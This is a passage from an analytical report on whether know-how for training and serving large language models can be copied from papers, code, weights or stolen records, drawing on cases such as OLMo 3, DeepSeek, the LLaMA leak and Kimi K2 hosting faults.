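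Researchers at Ai2 and Google DeepMind had already reported that QK-Norm helps. The Marin team had considered it but left it out because their smaller model and a trial of a larger one had been stable without it. They attribute this partly to "some hubris", but they had some reason for the decision, since Meta seems to have trained much bigger Llama 3 models without QK-Norm too. Similarly, the Glasgow physicists owned a book with a drawing of the short suspension they needed. Both groups had the answer in print but did not realize that it applied to them. Contact with experts did not solve Marin's problem, because those who commented disagreed and the tip was not enough.

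Two more faults came from the data. Questions from a mathematics test had got into the training set. The team had changed its software to exclude the file, but an old copy remained on the cluster. Then, near step 190,000, the training loss shifted abruptly while the loss on separate test text did not. The team suspected the shuffle, which moved item x to position (ax + b) mod N, where N is the number of items. This rule takes little compute but can leave long stretches of similar text together. The team discarded a final training stage of about 1.07 trillion tokens and repeated it with a better shuffle and cleaner mathematics data. Scores on one programming test rose from 29 to 43 percent, though the new data may account for much of that.

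The SmolLM3 team had also had trouble with shuffling, and each group discovered the problem separately. Both have now published, so a third group could learn about it from their accounts.

### OLMo 3 and the cost of finding settings

Ai2 has published the fullest record of a run, releasing the data, code, logs and intermediate copies of the weights for every stage of OLMo 3. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that training the 32-billion-weight version took about 56 days on up to 1,024 chips, which comes to $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. The model was trained on about a sixth as many tokens as Qwen 3 32B, a strong open-weight model of the same size from the Chinese company Alibaba, and came close to it in performance.

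A group with similar hardware could in principle rerun the whole recipe, but it would have more work to do if it changed the model. Ettinger and colleagues developed the recipe on models with 7 billion weights or fewer, then quickly applied it to the large one. Pretraining largely went to plan, but they had to repeat each stage of post-training with different settings because, they write, its theory is less developed. For example, they tried four learning rates at once and kept the best result. They lost at least a day to instability in the last stage.

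Not knowing the right settings is not a lack of tacit knowledge, because nobody at Ai2 knew them in advance either. Anyone can follow the search procedure, but it takes chip time. Open recipes have shortened the search. Pluralis' *From Base to Reasoning Model*, a company blog post, says that one researcher with one machine reproduced the main stages of post-training in weeks. The choices are now taught in a course at Argonne National Laboratory (2026), which lists the ways of splitting a model between chips, with advice on when to use each and in what order to add them.

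### How DeepSeek, xAI and Meta caught up

None of these open projects has matched the best commercial models. The companies that came close published less, so it is harder to tell how they did it. They may have hired people who already knew how, followed published recipes, trained on the outputs of another company's model (distillation), made the discoveries themselves, or used more computing power.

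Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into one capability score and estimates how many arithmetic operations were used to train each model. Its figures help assess the last explanation.

| Model | Developer | Release | Estimated operations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 133 |
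| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 147 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | March 2026 | no estimate | 156 |
| Muse Spark | Meta | April 2026 | no estimate | 155 |

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its V3 model with about a sixth of the computation estimated for GPT-4. V3 scored higher, although it came 21 months later, so its success was not due to greater computation. Nor was it due to hiring from the leading American laboratories, since by most accounts DeepSeek recruited mainly from Chinese universities. The remaining explanations are published work, distillation and the company's own discoveries.

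DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, is the best case for independent discovery. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, which worked through problems step by step before answering. OpenAI disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning to produce this ability, but withheld the training details and hid the model's full reasoning from users. R1 followed four months later. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing* finds that R1 did not fully catch up with o1-preview, but also that an open model had needed more than a year to match GPT-4. DeepSeek knew from OpenAI's announcement that the approach worked, which is hardness information, but could not have copied the hidden reasoning. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had signs of distillation, meaning that DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs. DeepSeek has denied doing this deliberately, while acknowledging that web pages in its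 training data contained text from OpenAI's models. The evidence needed to determine how much those outputs helped is not public.

DeepSeek also passed its knowledge on. According to Hugging Face, Moonshot AI based the architecture of Kimi K2 on DeepSeek-V3, and Alibaba had based its early models on Meta's Llama. Both companies started from designs whose faults others had already found.

xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, began with researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and other established laboratories and quickly built one of the world's largest clusters. Two years later, Grok 4 scored about the same as OpenAI's o3, released three months before it. Experienced people and exceptional computing power arrived together, so the case cannot separate them. But DeepSeek-V3.2 reached a similar score five months after Grok 4 with less than a hundredth of the estimated computation. If that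 estimate is even roughly right, so much computation was not necessary for the result, though it may have made up for less efficient methods.

The best evidence that people matter comes from Meta. It had money, chips, staff who had trained large models and its own records of that work, yet Llama 4 disappointed many users in April 2025. Meta then invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI, hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new laboratory, and recruited researchers from its rivals. A year after Llama 4, Meta's Muse Spark scored within three points of the best models that OpenAI and Google had released earlier that year.

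So papers, logs and computing power had not been enough to keep Meta at the front. Besides bringing in the recruits, Meta reorganized the work and spent more on computing, and the methods available to everyone improved during the year. One company's recovery is not enough evidence to tell which of these changes mattered most. Hymans would probably put more weight on the reorganization, since he found that well-funded weapons projects often failed because of bad management.

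### Bonuses and trade-secret suits

In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Offers that large would suggest that Meta wanted something it couldn't get from published papers. But they don't show that the missing knowledge was tacit in the strong sense. A recruit may bring secrets that could be written on a single page, or a talent for finding new methods, and hiring her also deprives a competitor of her work.

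The lawsuits concern files as well as people. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, accusing him of copying confidential material before taking a job at OpenAI. A month later it sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI staff to obtain xAI's source code and methods for building data centres quickly. OpenAI denied this. In February 2026 a judge dismissed the complaint against OpenAI but allowed xAI to revise it. In a criminal case in January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI chips and the software that runs its clusters.

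These companies evidently believe that an outsider could benefit from their documents. The files stolen from Google were about infrastructure, which public records cover least. But a company's complaints will focus on files however much skill matters, because it can sue over information it can identify but generally not over the skill an employee has gained. Evidence from recruitment is biased towards skill, since a company can legally hire a rival's engineer but not buy the rival's stolen code.

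### The four-month lag

Open-weight models give a rough measure of how long a lead lasts. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, they took the strongest open model available and found the latest date on which no closed model had been significantly better. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lag of three months for 2023 to October 2025.

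The test favours open models, because it counts one as having caught up if its score might plausibly equal the closed model's. If the open model's estimated score has to be higher, the lag grows to six months. Developers of open models may also tune them more heavily to public benchmarks. *how far behind are open models* suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as such benchmarks show, although poor hosting of open models may exaggerate it on private tests. In Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the lag is about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. Closed laboratories also hold back some of their strongest models, which do not count towards the measured lead because nobody outside can test them.

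The four-month lag between the best closed and open models measures the interval between releases, not how long it takes to learn to train a large model. A follower may have started work long before the leader published anything, and most of the leading open models come from companies that have already trained many, such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The lag would also fall to zero if a closed laboratory released the weights of its best model, even though nobody else would have learned how to produce them. Because the lag is averaged over whichever open model was best on each day, it reflects how quickly the most capable followers move, not how a group would fare on its first large run.

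## What people could do with model weights alone

Someone who obtains a model's weights can skip training, with all its crashes and restarts. In March 2023, many outsiders got this chance with LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta had trained.

### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers on request under a non-commercial licence. On 3 March, someone posted the files on the 4chan forum, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*.

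The first obstacle for most users was memory. At 16 bits per weight, even the smallest LaLMA, with 7 billion weights, takes up 14 gigabytes. Users shrank it by quantization, which rounds each weight to one of a few permitted values. Using 4 bits per weight allows 16 values and reduces the model to about 3.5 gigabytes. *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* (Willison, 2023) records that on 11 March someone reported running the small model on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer with 4 gigabytes of memory, at ten seconds per token. Two days later it was running on a phone at 26 seconds per token, and the day after that on an older phone at one second per token. Mondaq's *Llama Drama* reports that users ran the largest version, with 65 billion weights, on a single data-centre chip.

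LLaMA could continue a text but had little training in following instructions. On 13 March a Stanford team announced Alpaca, a version fine-tuned (trained further) on examples of instructions and answers. The team held back the new weights while it talked to Meta, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, but others repeated the work anyway. Manson, in *LLaMA Timeline*, thinks Eric Wang's program alpaca-lora mattered more than Alpaca itself, because the program did the same training within hours on one gaming graphics card.

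Wang's program used a shortcut called low-rank adaptation. Instead of changing a large table of weights W, it leaves W alone and learns two thin tables, B and A, whose product it adds:

W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they contain 65,536, or 0.4 percent as many. People could therefore train A and B cheaply and share them without sharing Meta's weights.

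All these projects started from Meta's weights rather than training a comparable model from scratch. They also used OpenAI's models. For example, Willison describes gpt4all, another LLaMA project from that March, as fine-tuned on 800,000 examples generated by GPT-3. The groups that trained their own equivalents later in 2023, such as OpenLLaMA, followed the description of the data and settings in Meta's paper, which anyone could read without the leak.

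### One model at different hosts

The same weights can perform differently depending on who runs them. In August 2025 OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, and many companies began running it on their own machines and selling access. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave each company's version a 30-question mathematics competition 32 times. The table shows the median scores, in percent, as reported in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025).

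| Host | First results | 20 August |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, Nebius, Fireworks, Deepinfra, Novita, Together.ai | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| Parasail | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Groq | 86.7 | 93.3 |
| Amazon | 83.3 | 80.0 |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0 | 93.3 |
| Google Vertex | not listed | 83.3 |

Another company, CompactifAI, scored 36.7 percent, but it sells compressed versions of open models, so it was probably not running the same weights.

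Azure's median was four questions below the best. An engineer there explained that Azure had been running an old version of vLLM, a free program for serving models, which ignored the setting for how long the model should reason, so every request for high effort got medium effort. Azure updated the program and caught up within days. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes a similar fault at Amazon when requests arrived through OpenRouter, a service that forwards them to many hosts. That may or may not explain Amazon's score here.

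Epoch AI found that the choice of host caused more variation in an open model's test scores than anything else. The Decoder reports that on a set of hard science questions, Epoch AI's scores for GLM-4.6, a Chinese model, ranged from about 80 percent at some hosts to below 40 at others. These gaps exaggerate how badly the hosts ran the weights, because Epoch AI also marked a question wrong if the host was too busy to answer or cut the answer short. Hosts did noticeably worse with GLM-4.6 than with an older, established model, which suggests that they correct many of their mistakes over time.

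Some differences between hosts may be harmless. *DiFR* (2025) describes an audit that sent the same 2,000 prompts to five hosts of a small Llama model, with random sampling turned off, and compared the outputs with a reference. The hosts differed substantially. Heavy quantization could explain this, but so could a different, equally reasonable prompt format. A divergence alone therefore doesn't show that a host is running the model badly.

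### Why Kimi K2 stopped calling tools

Moonshot AI noticed that its Kimi K2 model worked better at some hosts than at others. The company's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) announces an update to a public test of these hosts. The test focuses on tool calls, in which a model requests a program, such as a search engine, by writing the program's name and inputs in a fixed format. The test sends a host 4,000 requests and compares the replies with those from Moonshot's own service.

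vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* recounts an engineer's results from running the test on vLLM. On Moonshot's service, K2 made 1,286 tool calls, all valid. Run on vLLM from the published weights, it made 248, of which 218 were valid. The engineer found three causes for the difference.

- *A missing marker.* A chat template is a short script that turns a conversation into one continuous text, with markers to show whose turn it is. K2's template needed a setting that adds the marker for the model's turn. For security reasons, vLLM dropped any setting that the template's software did not explicitly declare, so K2 received a text that stopped after the user's message and often just carried on writing.
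- *An empty message.* When an earlier message contained no text, vLLM converted the blank into a small data structure. The template expected plain text and printed the structure into the prompt.
- *An unfamiliar label.* K2 expects earlier tool calls in a conversation to have labels in a particular form. If a different system had written them in another form, K2 tended to imitate it, and the part of vLLM that reads tool calls discarded the whole call.

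The engineer traced the first fault by assembling the prompt himself, bypassing vLLM's formatting. Moonshot's staff corrected the template to fix the first two faults. They also explained why labels had caused no trouble on their service, which silently renames all the old labels before they reach K2. After the fixes, 1,007 of K2's 1,325 calls on vLLM were valid, according to the article's table (its text gives 971). Many of the remaining errors were calls to tools that the user had not offered. Moonshot's service prevents these with another component, which the public software lacked.

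Anyone could write all of this down in a page, so it is relational tacit knowledge in Collins's sense. But an outsider could not have found the renaming step by studying the weights or the published template, because the step existed only in Moonshot's service. The people who built that service probably considered it routine, much as PPO's programmers may have considered reward scaling.

Moonshot later traced many other complaints to users choosing the wrong randomness settings. It now publishes a wider set of tests, which take about 15 hours on two eight-chip servers, and lets hosts try new models before release. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* concludes that the knowledge needed to run open weights correctly must be open too.

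Developers also make mistakes when serving their own models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that degraded its Claude models in August and September of that year. One sent some requests to the wrong servers, including 16 percent of one model's requests in the worst hour. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

The third fault involved numerical precision. Some steps in choosing the next token used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so they could produce different results for which token was most likely, and that token was sometimes dropped from the list. Engineers had patched this in December 2024. In August they fixed the mismatch and removed the patch, without knowing that it had also been hiding a separate fault in the software that finds the most likely tokens. Like the makers of Fogbank, they had been relying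 on something whose importance they did not recognize. Anthropic's usual tests did not detect the damage, and the company investigated only after weeks of user complaints. Some of the variation between hosts therefore comes from ordinary engineering errors, which even the people who trained the model can make.

### Serving DeepSeek-V3 on 96 chips

A host also has to run a model cheaply. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for any one token. Many of its layers each contain 256 small networks called experts, and the model sends each token to a few of them. To serve many users at once, a host spreads the experts over many chips. Tokens then have to travel between chips, and the chip with the most heavily used experts delays the others.

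In early 2025 DeepSeek published a library for moving tokens between chips, another for the experts' arithmetic, and a program that makes extra copies of busy experts. It also published performance measurements and a design for overlapping calculation with communication, but not its complete serving program. In May 2025 the developers of SGLang, a free program similar to vLLM, reported in LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) that they had reproduced DeepSeek's serving system on 96 Nvidia H100 chips.

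The SGLang team had to build much of what connected the parts. Reading a prompt and writing an answer strain the chips in different ways, so they put the two jobs on separate machines and wrote software to transfer the intermediate results. They also had to add a conversion step because DeepSeek's two libraries arranged data differently. The overlapping design splits the work in half so that the chips can calculate one half while the network transfers data for the other. But one of the communication commands stopped the processor from issuing further work, so a straightforward version left the chips idle. The team fixed this by issuing the calculations before that command.

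The table compares the results, in tokens per second for each eight-chip machine.

| | DeepSeek's live service | DeepSeek's published test | SGLang as run | SGLang, partly simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading prompts | about 32,200 | 62,713 | 50,302 | 59,337 |
| Writing answers | 14,800 | 18,598 | 22,282 | 17,373 |

The team says it nearly matched DeepSeek, but that claim depends on the simulated results in the last column. SGLang read prompts 20 percent more slowly than in DeepSeek's test, and the gap fell to about 5 percent only when the team simulated a perfectly even load on the experts. When generating text, SGLang came within 7 percent of DeepSeek's speed in a simulation of predicting several tokens at once, a feature the team had not fully integrated. SGLang's higher generation speed without this simulation came from a test with shorter texts and larger batches, so it doesn't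 show that SGLang was faster.

Even a 20 percent shortfall is a good result for a team working from published parts. The team thanked engineers from Nvidia, LinkedIn and several other organizations, but nobody from DeepSeek. Collins never found a laser builder who succeeded from documents alone. This team came close to doing so, although its documents included working code and it already specialized in serving models. A host without this know-how could still have run DeepSeek-V3. The simpler method the team used for comparison produced about a fifth as many output tokens on the same chips, so each answer would have been more expensive, but the model's abilities would have been the same.

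Others soon needed much less skill to do the same. LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes how the method was running Kimi K2 on 128 chips by July. NVIDIA's *Running DeepSeek-R1 Disaggregated with WideEP on H100s* reduces the set-up to a sample configuration and a list of commands. Some of the difficulty persists, since LMSYS's *Improving DeepEP MoE Load Balance in SGLang with Waterfill and LPLB* (2026) presented new ways to even out the load over a year later.

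### Running, adapting and training a successor

Plenty of evidence shows that outsiders can run a model from its weights. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) found that 24 of the 29 hosts they tracked in late 2025 offered at least one DeepSeek model. When they sent requests for DeepSeek-V3.2 to hosts chosen for speed, average throughput was about 90 percent higher than on DeepSeek's own service. They did not check whether the answers were as good, and the experience with Kimi K2 is a reason to doubt they always were.

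The LLaMA projects show that people can change a model's style or teach it to follow instructions within weeks and for little money. They are weaker evidence about harder changes to larger models. Fully retraining a model with hundreds of billions of weights requires spreading it over many machines, which brings back some of the difficulties of a large training run. Developers also need suitable examples or problems with automatically checkable answers, which do not come ready-made with the weights.

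There is hardly any evidence that weights alone enable someone to train a successor, though they do help. Their shapes reveal much of the architecture, and a developer can train the model further, use it to generate training examples, or compare a new training run with it. But the weights do not reveal the rest of the training recipe or the experiments that failed. Companies such as Moonshot AI that built on other developers' designs could also read the published papers, so their success does not show how much the weights contributed. An outsider might improve a copied model for some time by training it further without ever learning to produce an equally good one from scratch.

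### What stolen weights might lack

Open-weight models are easier to use than stolen ones. Even the LLaMA leak doesn't show what people could do with weights alone, because Meta had already published a paper on the models and code to run them.

OpenAI released gpt-oss with a lot of help for hosts. OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* warns them about an unfamiliar conversation format, a new 4-bit number format, and the need to give the model back its earlier reasoning between tool calls. OpenAI also supplied two reference programs, checked vLLM's version, and published tests and guides to running and fine-tuning the models. Hosts still made mistakes, and in *Errors in chat template compared to spec* a user reported that the template supplied with the model didn't match OpenAI's specification. Kimi K3 ran on vLLM on the day of its release in July 2026, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3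 Is Here* (2026), but only after vLLM's developers had adapted their program to the model's new architecture.

A thief who took only the weights would have no such guides and could not ask the developer for help. The architecture might include unpublished features, and the developer's software might be written for chips the thief did not have. Anthropic, for example, serves Claude on three kinds of chip, and each needs its own adjustments. If the thief got a detail of the prompt format wrong, the model might still write fluent text but fail at tool calls, as K2 did, and the thief might not realize how much better it could perform.

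These obstacles would be smaller if the thief also took the serving code or employed engineers who had spent years running open models. If the developer sold access to the same model, the thief could send test questions to both copies and compare the answers, as the engineer did with Kimi K2. The thief couldn't do this with an unreleased model.

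## Which findings carry over to large-model training

Someone who copies or steals a large model faces some of the same difficulties as the people who copied lasers, warheads and centrifuges. But model developers work in software, can rerun one another's programs, and belong to a large field whose members practise constantly. The table lists the main findings from the older cases and whether each one carries over.

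| Finding | Verdict for large models | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Documents are not enough | Weakens | Code contains steps that papers leave out, though larger models and new hardware still bring undescribed faults |
| Copiers need contact with a practitioner | Fails as a rule | Experienced teams have come close to an original without known help from its makers |
| Makers do not know what matters | Holds | Developers have credited the wrong part of a method and relied on fixes they did not fully understand |
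| Success is easy to recognise | Weakens | A badly trained model can still write fluent text |
| Knowing that a task is possible helps | Holds | Each release shows competitors what they can aim for |
| Skill decays when work stops | Untested, probably weakens | No leading developer has stopped for years, and the rest of the trade would carry on |
| Judgement goes beyond the code | Holds, but matters less | Developers must decide which small experiments to trust, but soon find out if they were wrong |
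| A copied artefact does not confer the ability to improve it | Weakens | People can train a copied model further, and the model can do some of the engineering |

### Papers, code and chips

Collins found no laser builder who had succeeded using written sources alone. But Meta roughly matched GPT-3 using OpenAI's paper and its own fixes, and the SGLang team nearly reproduced DeepSeek's serving system from published components. These cases show that copiers don't always need contact with the makers. However, both teams had done similar work before, and their members probably learned much of what they knew from colleagues. There is no clear case of newcomers training a strong large model from documents alone.

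Even a complete set of methods may be worth less than a large cluster. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the two using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They fitted the equation

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + β log C + period + developer + remainder

where y is a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and C is the computation used to train it. The period term captures progress that everyone shared. The developer term captures a company's lasting advantage at a given amount of computation, and the remainder covers whatever was peculiar to one model. Ten times as much computation adds 0.79 to the left-hand side, which would raise a score of 50 percent to about 69 percent.

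Computation accounted for 80 to 90 percent of the performance of the highest-scoring models, but company methods mattered more for smaller ones. Small developers, for instance, would have needed 60 times as much computation to match Microsoft's models. They would have needed only 2.3 times as much to match DeepSeek's, which is surprisingly low given DeepSeek's reputation for efficiency.

On these figures, a group with a rival's methods but few chips would still fall well short of the best models. But the equation probably understates the value of know-how. Keeping 16,000 chips working for two months takes skill, yet the equation counts the result as an effect of the chips. It also treats each company's advantage as constant, so the effect of a discovery partway through the period is included in the remainder.

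After allowing for company and release date, Mertens and colleagues found that, among the major developers, a model at the 90th percentile used computation 41 times more efficiently than one at the 10th. Some of that gap exists because the models were built for different purposes. It may also mean that a company cannot reliably repeat its own best work, like the scientist who found his second laser surprisingly hard to build.

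### Hidden causes and uncertain success

Builders of early lasers did not know that a short lead mattered, and the makers of Fogbank did not know that it depended on an impurity. Machine-learning researchers credited PPO's clipping with improvements that came largely from other choices in the code. Such mistakes are easier to correct in software, because a researcher can switch off one step and run the program again. Engstrom and colleagues tested 16 combinations of choices this way. But nobody can afford to repeat a full-size training run 16 times, so the largest models are the most likely to depend on something their makers have not noticed.

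Success is also harder to recognise than it was with lasers. SmolLM3 had a serious fault that its engineers noticed only by comparing it with an earlier model. Still, developers are better off than the physicists who argued over Weber's detectors. Developers have many different tests and can compare a new model with other people's, so they don't have to judge a training run only by the result it was meant to produce.

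Hardness information passes between competitors very easily. OpenAI's preview of o1 was enough for DeepSeek to learn that reinforcement learning could produce long reasoning. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND, uses reasoning models as an example of an idea that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer. A subtle training trick may leave no visible sign, so a developer can keep it secret for longer.

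### Practice and judgement

Like MacKenzie and Spinardi, Gorman (2002) warns in *Types of Knowledge and Their Roles in Technology Transfer*, based on the history of atomic weapons, that failing to preserve tacit knowledge could lead to uninvention. This can't yet be tested on large models, because the field is young and work has never paused. GPT-2 became far easier to train in the years after its release, but only because many people kept working on such models and put their improvements into free software. A company that stopped for five years could probably catch up by using that software and hiring.

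An industry-wide pause would be more damaging, because the files might survive intact while the chips and supporting programs they were written for disappeared. Anyone who revived them would then have the same problem Soviet programmers had with IBM's operating systems.

Training large models still requires judgement beyond the code because, as weapons designers said of their own work, the calculations are incomplete and somebody must decide how far to trust them. Model developers make this judgement when they use small experiments to predict what will happen at full size. The Marin team was wrong to leave out QK-Norm, but its run failed visibly, the team fixed it, and anyone can now read about the mistake. By contrast, designers who can no longer test a weapon may never learn which of their judgements were wrong.

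### The dispute over codification

Economists and sociologists disagree about whether any of this know-how has to stay tacit. Cowan, David and Foray (2000) described *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* as a sceptical economist's guide to tacit knowledge. They complained that the term had become "unproductively amorphous" and "now obscures more than it clarifies" (quoted in Kimble, *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*).

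Cowan and colleagues argue that most so-called tacit knowledge is uncodified. Somebody could write it down, but the benefit may not justify the time and money. If so, the boundary between tacit and explicit knowledge depends on incentives. People will codify more when copying becomes cheaper, when more readers want the result, or when staff leave so often that an employer cannot rely on memory. Cowan and colleagues also warn of what they call a displaced codebook. Experts who all learned from the same manual may stop opening it, and a visitor who sees this may wrongly conclude that their knowledge has never been written down.

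Collins accepts part of this. His example of a warehouseman whose firm finds it cheaper to keep him than to catalogue the stock fits standard economics. But he disagrees about collective tacit knowledge. In a passage in Knowledge Problem's *New Work on Tacit Knowledge*, he explains that individuals can only borrow such knowledge from their society, which keeps changing it. While balancing on a bicycle depends on the body, riding one in traffic depends on conventions that road users share and nobody has fully described. On this view, spending more on documentation would not be enough to capture such knowledge.

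Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall (2002), in *Why all this fuss about codified and tacit knowledge?*, raised two further objections. They argued that Cowan and colleagues had failed to separate knowledge about the world (know-what) from skill (know-how). They also argued that people can rarely write down a whole body of knowledge without losing something. For example, a person could not become a surgeon just by reading a complete account of how a surgeon operates.

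Another critic, Paul Duguid, objected that a document needs a codebook to explain how to read it. According to Kimble, Duguid thought this led either to codebooks that explain themselves, which is circular, or to an endless series of codebooks. Polanyi had gone further and called words, formulae and maps "strictly meaningless" without the tacit knowledge of the person using them.

Duguid's argument shows that a document needs a competent reader, but not necessarily one who has had contact with its author. In a trade with many competent readers, a document needs few others to explain it. An experienced engineer, for example, can understand an instruction to give each chip a different random seed without consulting another document.

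The evidence from machine learning mostly favours Cowan and colleagues. People have now written down PPO's reward scaling, the seeds in SmolLM3 and the step that renamed Kimi K2's tool-call labels, and each would fit on a page. Their argument works less well for causes that nobody has noticed. The makers of Fogbank could not have paid a clerk to record the impurity's role, because nobody had discovered it yet. Counting the research needed to discover it as a cost of codification would rescue the argument, but then almost any missing knowledge would count as merely expensive to codify.

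### Source code, settings, logs and chat

Model developers write down a great deal in the course of their work. An engineer who wants a computer to carry out a step must write out that step, and colleagues who work through chat leave an unintended record of their discussions.

- *Source code* contains every step but seldom the reason for it.
- *Configuration files* contain the values used in a particular run, such as the learning rate. A reader cannot tell from them which values took months to find and which somebody left at the default.
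- *Experiment logs* show what else the developers tried and how it turned out. They could save a copier from repeating failed experiments.
- *Internal chat* is the likeliest place to find reasons, doubts and arguments. It also shows who asked whom for help, which is part of Sims's transactional knowledge. But colleagues leave out what they all know, and they settle some matters by talking.

Recording skills that experts struggle to describe may also become cheaper. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) argues that language models can learn from experts' decisions, put the underlying knowledge into words and help pass it to novices. A company could then codify some of a researcher's judgement even if she couldn't explain it herself. If the method works for AI research, it will be worth paying to codify more knowledge, as Cowan and colleagues would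 predict. But a rule that predicts an expert's choices may still be hard for a beginner to apply, like Polanyi's formula for riding a bicycle.

None of these records supports the claim that software removes the problem of tacit knowledge altogether. A program's results depend on the hardware, the other software and the size of the model, as well as on its code. SmolLM3's fault appeared when the engineers split the model between chips. Azure served gpt-oss badly because it had an old version of another program. Marin's recipe worked for a model with 8 billion weights but failed for one with 32 billion. In each case, engineers had to find out why code that ran exactly as written gave a poor result.

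Some knowledge inside a company is not secret but is still hard to extract from files. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get*, which discusses working at an AI company, says that how an organization works and how far to trust particular people is "pretty hard to assess as an outsider, but it's not actually secret". It also reports that inside information had moderately changed some employees' views about the risk from misaligned AI, while others at leading companies thought what they had learned was not so important. These are views about risk, so they are only indirect evidence about the value of inside knowledge for training.

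### Stealing weights, code or the whole record

The outcome of a theft depends on how much the thief takes and who will use it. A thief who takes only the weights has a finished model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this an immediate capability that needs no further research, although the trouble outsiders had in running Kimi K2 suggests this is a little optimistic. They also note that weights can reveal some of the methods used to create them, but the thief would still need other people's methods to produce a successor.

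A thief who also takes the code can see how the developer prepares prompts, handles tool calls and spreads the model over chips. Seeing this would remove most of the obstacles to running the model. If the thief also gets the training code and settings, an experienced team with enough chips and similar data could attempt the training recipe. The team would have trouble when it changed something, such as the chip type or model size, because the code would not explain which choices depended on which conditions.

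The logs, internal documents and chat would supply many of those explanations. Taking the whole written record is the closest a thief can come to hiring the team, and it would leave out mainly what people never wrote down, never noticed or learned through practice. The thief would also have to search the record for what was useful. Los Alamos needed special software to make two million documents useful to its own staff, and outsiders would know even less about which messages mattered. Language models could make that search much faster.

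People who write about AI security disagree about how much a thief could take in this way. In *Lock Down the Labs*, part of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner names model weights and algorithmic secrets as the two key assets to protect. By treating know-how as a set of secrets, he implies that a rival could use it once it got out. Experts at RAND's workshop gave this view some support, saying that some of the most important ideas, such as the attention mechanism in today's language models, are compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

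But the RAND study also gives reasons to doubt that secrets are enough. It lists knowledge in researchers' heads among the things a company must protect, and concludes that a stolen training recipe is valuable only to someone with the computing power, data and engineering talent to use it. Hugging Face's view that people learn to train models by doing it supports this doubt. The two positions are compatible if the buyer is an established laboratory. DeepSeek or Meta could do a lot with one overheard idea, but Libya's centrifuges show that even a complete package may be of little help to a buyer without engineers.

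Stolen methods also lose value. The RAND study cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a group that kept using the same methods for two years would need eight times as much computation as a group using the latest ones. A group that copied the methods perfectly but could not improve them would therefore fall behind.

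To limit theft, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing information within a company so that few people know everything. This would reduce what one thief or departing employee could take, but it would probably also restrict the conversations through which newcomers learn and specialists make decisions together. The RAND study acknowledges the general conflict between security and work, and predicts that it will be sharper for methods than for weights, because protecting methods interferes with more of people's daily work.

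### A copied model that can do engineering

A stolen language model can write and debug software, so it can help its new owners with some of the engineering needed to build another model. The older cases offer no precedent for this, since a stolen centrifuge, for example, could not do any of the work of building another one.

Philosophers disagree about whether to call that ability tacit knowledge. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it, meaning rules that affect a system's behaviour but are represented only implicitly. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) points out that Davies himself denied that neural networks have such knowledge, and agrees with Collins that collective tacit knowledge belongs to communities. Either way, people can copy a model's programming skill exactly,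 as a file, without having written it out as rules, whereas tacit skill used to spread only through the people who had it.

Copying a model does not necessarily copy its developer's skill at training models. A model trained on public text will have learned what people publish about training, including the logbooks and playbooks, but it will have learned a company's private lessons only if the company trained it on internal records.

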